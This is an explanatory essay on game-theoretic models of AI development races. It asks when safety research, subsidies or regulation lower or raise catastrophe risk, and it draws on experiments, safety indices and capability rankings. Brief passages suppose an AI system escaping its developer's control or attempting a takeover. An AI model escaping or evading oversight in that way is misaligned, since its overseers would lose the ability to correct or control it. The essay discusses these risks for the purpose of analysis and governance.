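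Economists disagree about whether more teams make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that pushing a dangerous activity past some unknown threshold threatens every competitor's survival. In his model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of race, in which firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms means that more go to speed and fewer to safety, which raises the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when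 it arrives.

They also find a critical market size, below which reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm. Above it the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is below or above the critical size. When there are few firms, some of the extra resources may go into safety. A grant of computing power for safety work could therefore help in a concentrated industry and backfire in a crowded one, at least if firms can use the computing power, or the money it saves them, to go faster.

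### Two teams that know each other's strength

To see what safety research does, take two teams whose capabilities are public. The leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. The follower can win only by choosing slightly less than $s-\Delta$, which gives it a payoff of about $s-\Delta$. If it stays behind, it gets $(1-e)s$. It is indifferent when

$$s-\Delta=(1-e)s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

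The leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the enmity, because the follower would undercut it if it were any more careful. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, humanity's chance of survival is $0.2/0.4=50\%$.

Every safety level from $\Delta$ to $\Delta/e$ is an equilibrium (here, from 20% to 50%). At the lower levels, though, the follower would be worse off winning than losing, because it has chosen so little safety. Armstrong and colleagues use the highest level, which seems the most reasonable prediction.

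### Two kinds of safety research

The following extension is not in the 2013 paper. It uses the same two teams and adds research that both can use.

Suppose first that the research makes safety cheaper, so that a level of safety $s$ slows a team by only $ks$. This lowers the alignment tax. To overtake the leader, the follower now has to give up $\Delta/k$ of safety instead of $\Delta$. It is indifferent when

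$$s-\frac{\Delta}{k}=(1-e)s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\Delta}{ke}.$$

If a given level of safety uses up only 0.8 times as much of a team's lead as before, the chance of survival rises from 50% to $0.2/(0.8\times0.4)=62.5\%$, because the leader can be safer with the same lead. Halving the amount used up would make the leader completely safe.

Now suppose instead that the research gives even a team that takes no precautions a chance $f$ of avoiding disaster, so that a team with precautions $s$ has a chance $f+(1-f)s$. Let $f=0.2$. If the leader kept its precautions at 0.5, the chance of survival would be 60%. But the follower would undercut the leader, because it would get $0.6\times0.6=0.36$ by staying behind and about $0.2+0.8\times0.3=0.44$ by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.3 and winning.

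The leader has to reduce its precautions until undercutting no longer pays. Writing $S$ for the chance of survival when the leader wins, the follower is indifferent when

$$S-(1-f)\Delta=(1-e)S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S=\frac{(1-f)\Delta}{e}.$$

This gives $0.8\times0.5=40\%$, ten percentage points lower than without the research. The leader's precautions have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The research has made it less dangerous for the follower to win carelessly, so the leader can stay in front only by being less careful itself.

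A large enough floor does help. The follower's precautions cannot go below zero, so the leader can always choose $s=\Delta$ and still win, which guarantees survival of at least $f+(1-f)\Delta$. Survival is lowest, at about 38%, when the floor is about 0.23. It then rises, passing 50% at a floor of 0.375 and reaching 60% at 0.5.

The harm remains even when nobody knows anyone's capability. The same reasoning then gives $S=\mu/(ken)$ for safety that slows teams less and $S=(1-f)\mu/(en)$ for a modest floor, so survival changes by the same factors as before. But the harm depends on the teams settling at the safest equilibrium. With a floor of 0.2, the range of possible equilibria narrows from 20–50% to 36–40%, so the research makes teams safer if they would otherwise have ended up near the bottom of the range.

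Many real techniques would do some of both. A better automatic monitor, for example, might cost less to run than the old one and also catch some of the mistakes of developers who put little effort into safety. On this model, researchers who expect a race should give more weight to whether a technique avoids slowing down careful developers, and less to how much it protects careless ones.

### The same research under a rule

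Suppose a common rule requires both teams to take precautions of at least 0.5. The follower can't go below that, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win. Each kind of research then has a different effect:

| | Survival in a race | Survival if precautions must be at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No new research | 50% | 70% |
| Safety costs 0.8 of its old speed | 62.5% | 75% |
| Free floor of 0.2 | 40% | 76% |

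The free floor, which did harm in the race, is now slightly better than cheaper safety. This assumes the rule requires a fixed amount of precaution. If it instead required a 50% chance of survival, a team with the free floor could comply with precautions of only 0.375. The leader would choose 0.575, and survival would fall from 70% to 66%. A regulator who sets a standard for results would have to raise it as the research improves.

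Governance can also reduce the enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by every firm to donate a share $\tau$ of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms regard those donations as a fraction $e_d$ as bad as a disaster, the pledge has the same effect on safety as lowering their enmity to

$$e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_d}.$$

In the two-team example with $e_d=0.4$ as well, a pledge of half the profits reduces the effective enmity from 0.4 to 0.25 and raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%. Both teams are better off, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the profits they give away. The free floor would still lower the chance of survival, from 80% to 64%, because the pledge doesn't stop the follower from undercutting.

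Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only if all competitors sign, so that no firm gives away its profits while others keep theirs. Enforcement is a harder problem because, as they acknowledge, a firm with such an AI might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence on whether people in a race take more risks when the risks become smaller. The experiment was a two-player contest in which each player ran an imaginary company. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

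In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more money right away. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

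Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would each expect 59 units. Two who always chose unsafe development would each expect about 61 units with the 10% maximum, but only 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum.

Players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the experimenters had predicted they would be. A separate test of players' appetite for gambling did not predict their choices.

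The 10% group is the experiment's closest match to a race after a big safety improvement. Its players took only slightly more risks than those in the 60% group. Multiplying the average share of unsafe choices by the maximum risk gives a setback risk of about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If players in the 10% group had been as careful as those in the 60% group, their figure would have been 5.6%. Their extra risk-taking therefore offset less than one point of a 28-point improvement, far less than in the two-team example, where the race more than cancelled the benefit of the free floor.

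The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters added the 10% group later, after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted, and 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared in the analysis controlling for nationality and other characteristics. Players in the riskier groups already chose unsafe development more than half the time, which left less room for an increase. And a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an existential catastrophe would hurt everyone.

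The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had just chosen safe development were more likely to switch to unsafe development if they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were if anything more likely to choose it again. The experimenters also had not planned these analyses in advance. If real developers copy each other in the same way, one company that visibly neglects safety could do more damage than a small change in the underlying danger.

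### What a single choice leaves out

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their level of safety once and never see how a rival responds. In a real race, a leader can slow down and wait to see whether others do the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Caution could also spread if teams copied one another, but the 2013 model does not include copying.

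*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds, in which each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. More successful strategies spread through the population. In one case, the final prize matters much more than profits along the way, all developers compete with each other on equal terms, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. Safe development then spreads without regulation if ignoring safety has more than about a 78% chance of causing a disaster. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe development spreads.

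Safety research can backfire here too. If it cut the danger of careless development from 85% to 70%, unsafe development would win instead of safe development, and disasters would go from absent to likely. If it instead reduced the speed advantage of unsafe development from 1.5 to 1.25, the upper limit would fall from 78% to 73%, so at a danger of 75% safe development would spread where it previously had not. The contrast between making carelessness less dangerous and reducing its speed advantage therefore doesn't depend on having the teams choose only once.

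The contrast might be less sharp in practice, because competition between developers is uneven. In simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, unsafe development was much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few. Arranging developers in a regular grid, where each had the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. A regulator might therefore influence a whole industry by persuading a few well-connected companies.

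Teams in the 2013 model also can neither stop nor learn partway through the race that the technology is more or less dangerous than they thought. Both omissions matter for research, because research often produces such evidence and states racing over many years would have time to act on it.

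## Races between states, and safety gains spent on speed

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two rival states that, unlike the teams in the one-shot race, can keep studying a dangerous technology and deploy it later. They find that making the technology safer can raise the chance of disaster, because states that had been holding back start to use it. Their examples include autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise leaders in a crisis. The disaster, which could be an accidental nuclear war, always hurts both states but need not be existential.

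### Two states that can wait

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, regardless of its effort. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows or, above level 1, deploy a less capable version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster or failure.

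Below level 3, deployment can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. More capable versions are more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. If both states deploy, the more capable version goes first. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order.

As in the one-shot race, the enmity $e$ measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Here it is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. A state that waits may reach level 3 and win safely, but its rival may win or cause a disaster first.

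### When a safer technology raises the risk

In one of the paper's examples, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level, and enmity is 0.3. A level-2 state that deploys the less capable version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Safety research changes the danger of deploying the most capable version a state can build.

If this danger is above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both use the less capable version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the less capable version immediately, the laggard waits, and both use the most capable version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both states deploy from the start, using the most capable version they have.

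Solving the model with these numbers, and again with enmity at 0.6, gives the chance that the race ends in disaster:

| Danger of the most capable version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 15% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

At the lower enmity, research that cuts the danger from 25% to 15% raises the overall risk from 3.7% to 16.0%. Further research would then lower the overall risk, but only to 5.3%, because the example doesn't let the danger fall below 5%. At the higher enmity, the same cut lowers the overall risk by more than ten percentage points, because both states were already deploying the most capable version they had and couldn't respond by becoming less cautious.

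Safety research is therefore more likely to help when the rivals are more hostile, although hostility never makes the race itself safer. When they are less hostile, a safety improvement has to be larger before it helps.

Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result for two states that are both at level 2, provided the less capable version is safe enough and has a middling chance of success. Above some threshold of danger, the states then stop using the most capable version and the overall risk drops, from about 22% to 8.7% in the example with enmity 0.3. For a race with a leader and a laggard, Stafford and colleagues rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of values.

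They also assume that when several equilibria exist, the states settle on the one with the lowest risk, which makes the starting point look safer. If the states in the example expected each other to be reckless after drawing level, the overall risk at a danger of 25% would be 10.4% instead of 3.7%. Cutting the danger to 15% would still raise the overall risk.

Sometimes the states' response offsets only part of the safety gain. Suppose the danger from the most capable version stays at 25%, while research cuts the danger from the less capable one from 5% to 2%. If nobody changed their behaviour, the overall risk would fall from 3.7% to 1.5%. But the leader now finds it worthwhile to deploy immediately instead of waiting, which cancels more than three quarters of that reduction and leaves the risk at 3.2%.

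Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety result until it makes a powerful technology much safer, or work on a less powerful version that states might use instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had so far not fielded, partly for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest improvement might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to use. This advice is hard to follow because a researcher would need to know how close a government is to deploying the technology, and because large improvements usually build on small ones that people have shared.

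### Frustrated laggards

How a knowledge gap between two states affects the overall risk depends on how hostile they are and how well the laggard's technology works. A laggard that has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, waits to deploy. If it catches up, both states start deploying, so the closer race is more dangerous. But a hostile laggard with fairly effective technology deploys it immediately despite the risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which lowers the overall risk.

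Stafford and colleagues multiply the enmity by the chance that a level-1 version does something other than fail harmlessly. Under certain conditions on the other quantities, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when this product is above a threshold, and less dangerous when it is moderately below. If the product is no more than twice the danger of the cautious option, nobody deploys before reaching level 3 and there is no risk. For example, if the cautious option has a 1% chance of disaster and the level-1 version has a 10% chance of not failing harmlessly, the race is safe up to an enmity of 0.2.

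Giving safety knowledge to a laggard could therefore help or harm, depending on whether the laggard was about to gamble. The evidence that laggards gamble is thin, even in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### Uncertainty about the rival

The two states in this model always know each other's level. In practice they have to guess, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the journal version of their work on information hazards, work out how much luck a one-shot race needs before public knowledge becomes safer than secrecy. If one state's score is ahead by $D$, it wins with probability

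$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-mD}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. In the case they plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and very high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At $m=6$, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. States that don't know even their own strength are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

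Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. But the case fits the theory less well than they suggest, because most of the American build-up came after the misunderstanding had ended. The American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

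Their account of the atomic bomb is more persuasive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once it became clearer how to build a bomb, the United States spent heavily and went ahead with the first test despite a physicist's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. On this view, research that makes AI progress more predictable could encourage racing even if it also helps make systems safe.

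### Cheaper computing power

A government that can't control how carefully developers work may still be able to influence what they pay for computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If it spends $X_p$ on performance and $X_s$ on safety, its performance $p$ and its odds $s$ of avoiding a disaster are

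$$p=BX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s=AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}.$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the spending is, and $\theta$ is the severity of the trade-off. The larger $\theta$ is, the harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the odds rise by 19% if $\theta=0.5$ and fall by 16% if $\theta=1.5$. In a race between identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$. Jensen and colleagues checked this and their other claims numerically at many points but did not prove them.

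Safety research therefore has a benefit that is not in the Stafford model. If research lowers $\theta$ below $\alpha/\beta$, cheaper computing power makes systems safer, when it would otherwise have made them more dangerous.

The effect of subsidising one developer is less predictable. A large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can be careful and still win. This assumes the developer wants only to win and gains nothing extra from a more capable system. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk.

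Jensen and colleagues find that giving the subsidy to the most careful developer reliably improves safety only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. If the developers' beliefs are closer, helping the more careful one often lowers safety. The condition about the winner may not hold for AI, because a losing developer's system might also escape control.

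### What states would have to believe

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* opens with a story about an alignment breakthrough that works on many AI systems with little loss of performance, and that every relevant company and government knows about. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* continues the story several years later, when the systems companies deploy are just as risky as before. States would cancel a safety gain in this way only if their beliefs met several conditions.

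A safety improvement gives states a reason to deploy only if they already think the technology is dangerous and are holding back for that reason. A state that is waiting because the technology doesn't work yet, or because a treaty forbids it, has no reason to deploy when the danger falls. A state that never took the danger seriously will have deployed already. Each state must also believe that the improvement is real and applies to its own systems. Its expectations about its rival's beliefs matter too, because in the Stafford model, whether a leader waits or deploys can depend on what it expects both states to do if the laggard catches up.

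The Stafford model assumes that the states know the danger exactly. Suppose instead that the most capable version has a 25% chance of disaster, but both states in the low-enmity example believe it is 15%. They deploy it from the start, and the true overall risk is 26.7%. Research that actually reduced the danger to 15% would lower the overall risk to 16.0%, with none of the gain offset by riskier behavior. Research that only corrected the states' belief would lower the overall risk further, to 3.7%, because they would stop deploying. False reassurance could raise the overall risk for cautious states from 3.7% to 26.7%.

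So the danger of compensation is greatest when governments understand the risk well and are close to deploying. When they underestimate the risk, which seems at least as likely with a new technology, both safeguards and evidence of danger should help.

Even then, an exact offset would be unusual. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes Gerald Wilde's 1982 theory of risk homeostasis, in which people have a target level of risk and take more chances when a safety device brings them below it. A fixed target would make them offset every safety gain exactly, but the states in the Stafford model have no such target. They compare the danger with how bad losing would be, so a safety improvement may not change their behaviour, or it may lead them to deploy and leave them much worse off.

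### Seat belts and helmets

In the best-known claim of full compensation, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with compulsory safety equipment, such as seat belts, drove more dangerously, which offset all the lives the equipment saved. Slate's *The Insidious Idea About “Safety” That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* reports that tests of risk compensation usually give ambiguous results or contradict the idea. When Peltzman's article came out, California was the only American state without a compulsory motorcycle-helmet law. Twenty-eight states then repealed theirs after a campaign that drew on risk-compensation arguments, and Slate calls the result tragic.

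Accident records don't show a standard rate of compensation, because they leave out the crashes that safety devices prevented, and because drivers who choose safer cars may already be more careful. Still, if compensation were normally complete, safety equipment would have saved few lives, and the evidence suggests that helmets and seat belts have saved many.

Sport is closer to a race, since players gain by beating each other. A 2004 study cited in *Alignment Backfire* found that compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey were associated with more aggressive play. That is evidence of some compensation, but it doesn't show whether players were injured more often.

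The AI race experiment also put people in competition, and its players gave up very little of the safety gain. Gan estimates that 26–34% of a safety gain in AI is lost, as a later section explains. Partial compensation therefore seems a better starting assumption than full compensation. But a driver can go slightly faster, whereas a government deciding whether to field a weapon often faces a yes-or-no choice, and averages over millions of drivers are a poor guide to one such decision.

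## The argument that research without regulation raises risk

Safety research could also raise the risk without making anyone less careful. If only careful laboratories use a new safeguard and it slows them down, a reckless laboratory becomes more likely to lead. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, rests this argument on four premises:

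- Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster than other laboratories do.
- Cautious laboratories improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless laboratories are more likely to kill everyone.
- Without a strong campaign for regulation, cautious laboratories adopt more of the new safeguards than reckless ones do.

Suppose researchers show that AI systems need another safeguard. Cautious laboratories adopt it and fall slightly behind those that don't. Investors prefer the leading laboratories, which also have better AI to help with their research. The gap therefore grows until the cautious laboratories have little influence. Unlike risk compensation, this doesn't require any laboratory to change its attitude to risk.

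The post's author thinks the world already has strong research and weak regulation, and considers this worse than having little of either. With less research, cautious laboratories would take only their own moderate precautions, and a lucky breakthrough could still put them in the lead. The best case is strong research that regulators turn into requirements for everyone.

### How much of a lead a safeguard is worth

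The premises imply that the leader is more likely to be reckless, but not that total risk goes up, because the safeguard also makes the cautious laboratory safer. Total risk rises only if the first effect is larger than the second.

In an invented example, two laboratories, one cautious and one reckless, are equally likely to lead, and only the leader's AI can cause a catastrophe. The risk is 20% if the cautious laboratory leads and 60% if the reckless one does, so the total risk is 40%. A new safeguard halves the cautious laboratory's risk to 10%, but the reckless one ignores it.

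| | Cautious laboratory's chance of leading | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 50% | 40% |
| Safeguard with a high cost in speed | 30% | 45% |
| Safeguard that breaks even | 40% | 40% |
| Safeguard with a low cost in speed | 48% | 36% |

Write $r_c$ for the cautious laboratory's original risk, $r_c'$ for its risk with the safeguard, and $r_r$ for the reckless laboratory's risk. The safeguard raises total risk if it costs the cautious laboratory more than a fraction

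$$\frac{r_c-r_c'}{r_r-r_c'}$$

of its chance of leading. In the example this is 10/50, or a fifth. If the reckless laboratory's risk were 90%, it would be only an eighth. Even a perfect safeguard, which removed all of the cautious laboratory's risk, would do harm in the original example if it cost that laboratory more than a third of its chance.

### Have the more careful companies fallen behind?

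The author calls the premise that caution slows a laboratory "perhaps the weakest" of the four, but still leans towards believing it. Safety tests use computing power, and a laboratory may have to retrain a model that fails them. A cautious laboratory may also turn down profitable work. Anthropic, for example, lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products.

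Even so, the more careful companies were ahead in 2026. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in July on their safety practices, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an index of capability. The table compares the two for five companies, with capability scores from October and November:

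| Company | Safety score | Capability score of best model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 60 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 32 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 |

The top three capability scores come from *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, and the other two come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Investors also had not clearly abandoned Anthropic, the company with the best safety score. According to iXBT, it was hoping to raise about $100 billion by selling shares, at a valuation of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

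The pattern is less consistent when users judge the models. On the website Arena, people vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site ITHome, lists Google's models in the first three places at the end of November. Meta's best model came fourth, roughly level with Anthropic's best, although Meta's safety score of 1.32 is half of Anthropic's. In a separate ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), Alibaba came ninth with a safety score of 0.87, and xAI came 29th with a score of 0.65.

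These comparisons can't show how much caution slows a company down. A rich company can afford both a large safety team and a lot of computing power, and Anthropic might be even further ahead if it were less careful. Caution may have set OpenAI back. Its best model had slipped to fourth on the capability index by 9 November, after the company had paused some of its work for safety reasons.

The safety scores are also a rough measure of caution. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that four companies did not answer its survey. Those four received the lowest scores, so some of the gap may reflect missing information.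 One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

A bigger problem for the argument's critics is that the leading companies have not taken very strong precautions. Anthropic's overall grade was only a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for existential safety. So the evidence suggests that a company can be moderately cautious and still lead. We can't infer much from it about safeguards strong enough to prevent a takeover, which could put a company at a much greater disadvantage.

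### Does the leader pull away?

The argument also depends on a small lead growing. In June 2026, Anthropic's best model was nearly five points ahead of any other company's on Artificial Analysis's capability index. By late October, Anthropic led OpenAI by one point. Google then took first place, and Anthropic regained it in November. *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, from PYMNTS, described the last change as the frontier changing hands "again". Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between June and November, so the sizes of the leads aren't comparable, but no company was steadily pulling ahead.

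The gap between the leader and companies further back may be growing. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version of the index. In the October version, the gap was 12 points, even counting a model whose developer had not yet released its weights. But the October version uses different tests, which could explain much of the change.

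Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leading company's advantage may start to compound. On the 2026 rankings, the leader would probably have been one of the companies with better safety scores. The premise that capable laboratories advance faster therefore supports the argument only if careful companies lose their lead because of their caution before the compounding begins.

### Who adopts safeguards without a rule

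The evidence for uneven adoption is stronger. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Its grades for xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F between December 2025 and July 2026, while Anthropic's stayed at C+. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the poor December grades on a lack of regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. Companies have other reasons to be careful, such as the threat of lawsuits, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many of them probably see falling behind as the more pressing threat to their survival.

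Meta is a partial exception, because it rose from a D to a D+ and published a more detailed safety framework. But compliance deadlines were approaching in the United States and the European Union, so its improvement may be evidence that regulation spreads safeguards.

Cautious laboratories may also reject the safeguards that would most reduce their chance of leading. In the invented example, a laboratory that cared about total risk would not adopt a safeguard that left it with a 30% chance of leading. Something similar may already be happening. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. A laboratory that rejects a safeguard for this reason keeps its position, so the research behind the safeguard neither reduces nor increases risk there.

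### When both laboratories finish

Reckless laboratories are almost by definition more dangerous, though whether it matters which laboratory finishes first is much less obvious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to build AI far more capable than people. But it also describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many actors determines the outcome because each can take a dangerous step alone. The paper cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

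The curse weakens the argument against safety research. Suppose both laboratories in the example eventually build their AI, and either system can cause a catastrophe independently of the other. The total risk is $1-0.8\times0.4=68\%$ without the safeguard and $1-0.9\times0.4=64\%$ with it, regardless of who finishes first. The safeguard no longer raises the risk, but it lowers it only slightly because the reckless laboratory still builds its AI.

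Which laboratory finishes first matters most if that laboratory can then stop the others or protect the world from their systems. People who expect this have the most reason to worry about slowing down a careful laboratory.

### Cheaper precautions and customers who want safety

The author accepts that safety research might make testing cheaper, which can reduce risk by making a cautious laboratory more likely to lead. Suppose research lowers the cost of precautions that the cautious laboratory already takes, raising that laboratory's chance of leading from 50% to 55%. Total risk falls from 40% to 38%, although neither laboratory has become safer.

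If a safeguard takes few enough resources for both laboratories to use, and it halves the risk from each, total risk falls to 20%. Even limited adoption by the reckless laboratory can help. In the case where the cautious laboratory's chance of leading falls to 30%, the research leaves total risk unchanged if the reckless laboratory uses enough of it to cut its own risk from 60% to about 53%.

The author acknowledges that safety could also help a laboratory win customers, since businesses don't want their data leaked. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the businesses money, and both they and the supplier can pay for safety training that makes accidents rarer. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend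 more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The supplier may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

The model doesn't settle the question for existential risk. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, which leaves out the trade-off that worries the post's author. Customers also need some way to tell which product is safer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that drug companies compete hard without neglecting safety because regulators must approve their products, failures bring huge liabilities, and patients and doctors prefer medicines with proven safety. AI buyers find safety hard to judge, especially when the failures that matter most are rare. Research that makes safety measurable could help, but a business would still have little reason to pay extra for protection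 against a catastrophe that would hurt its competitors just as much.

### Research as the basis for a rule

The best case in this argument depends on safety research, because regulators need tests and standards to enforce. Suppose a rule makes both laboratories use the safeguard, which slows them equally and halves the risk from each. Total risk is then 20%, compared with 45% if only the cautious laboratory uses the safeguard and 40% if nobody has invented it. If such a rule is impossible without the research, the research lowers expected risk as long as it has more than a 20% chance of leading to the rule.

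The author recommends spending more on lobbying, advocacy and policy work, and taking the money from research only if necessary. The effect of any resulting regulation would depend on how strict it is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use, and finds that a low minimum standard can backfire. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards do increase spending on safety, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

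Governments could also help careful laboratories keep their lead without regulating every safeguard. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposes limiting how many actors can deploy AI in high-risk ways, for instance by securing the trained parameters of powerful models so that a reckless group can't steal and deploy them.

### Which research the argument covers

The argument applies most strongly to safeguards that slow developers down a lot, have no commercial value, and are unlikely to become law. Examples could include a long series of tests that only the most careful company will run before using a new model internally, or a training method that makes a model much safer but considerably less capable. Research showing that such measures are necessary would also be risky if it persuaded only the laboratories that were already careful.

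The argument is weak when applied to cheaper monitoring, techniques that also make products more reliable, or better protection against theft, and it doesn't apply to tests that a regulator is ready to require. A funder who accepts all four premises could therefore move money from costly safeguards to cheap ones, as well as pay for lobbying.

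## Developers who will give up only so much for safety

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has a simple model of which safeguards developers use. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), he assumes that a developer must give up some usefulness to gain safety, and will give up only a limited amount, which he calls the developer's safety budget.

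Someone who wants the developer to be safer can either research ways to remove more risk for the same sacrifice or persuade or pressure the developer to sacrifice more. That could range from adopting a few more precautions to not training or releasing a model whose dangers the developer can't control.

### A menu of safety measures

Suppose a developer can choose from three measures, and that their effects simply add up. The numbers are invented.

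| Measure | Risk removed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 points | 2% |
| B | 5 points | 3% |
| C | 8 points | 10% |

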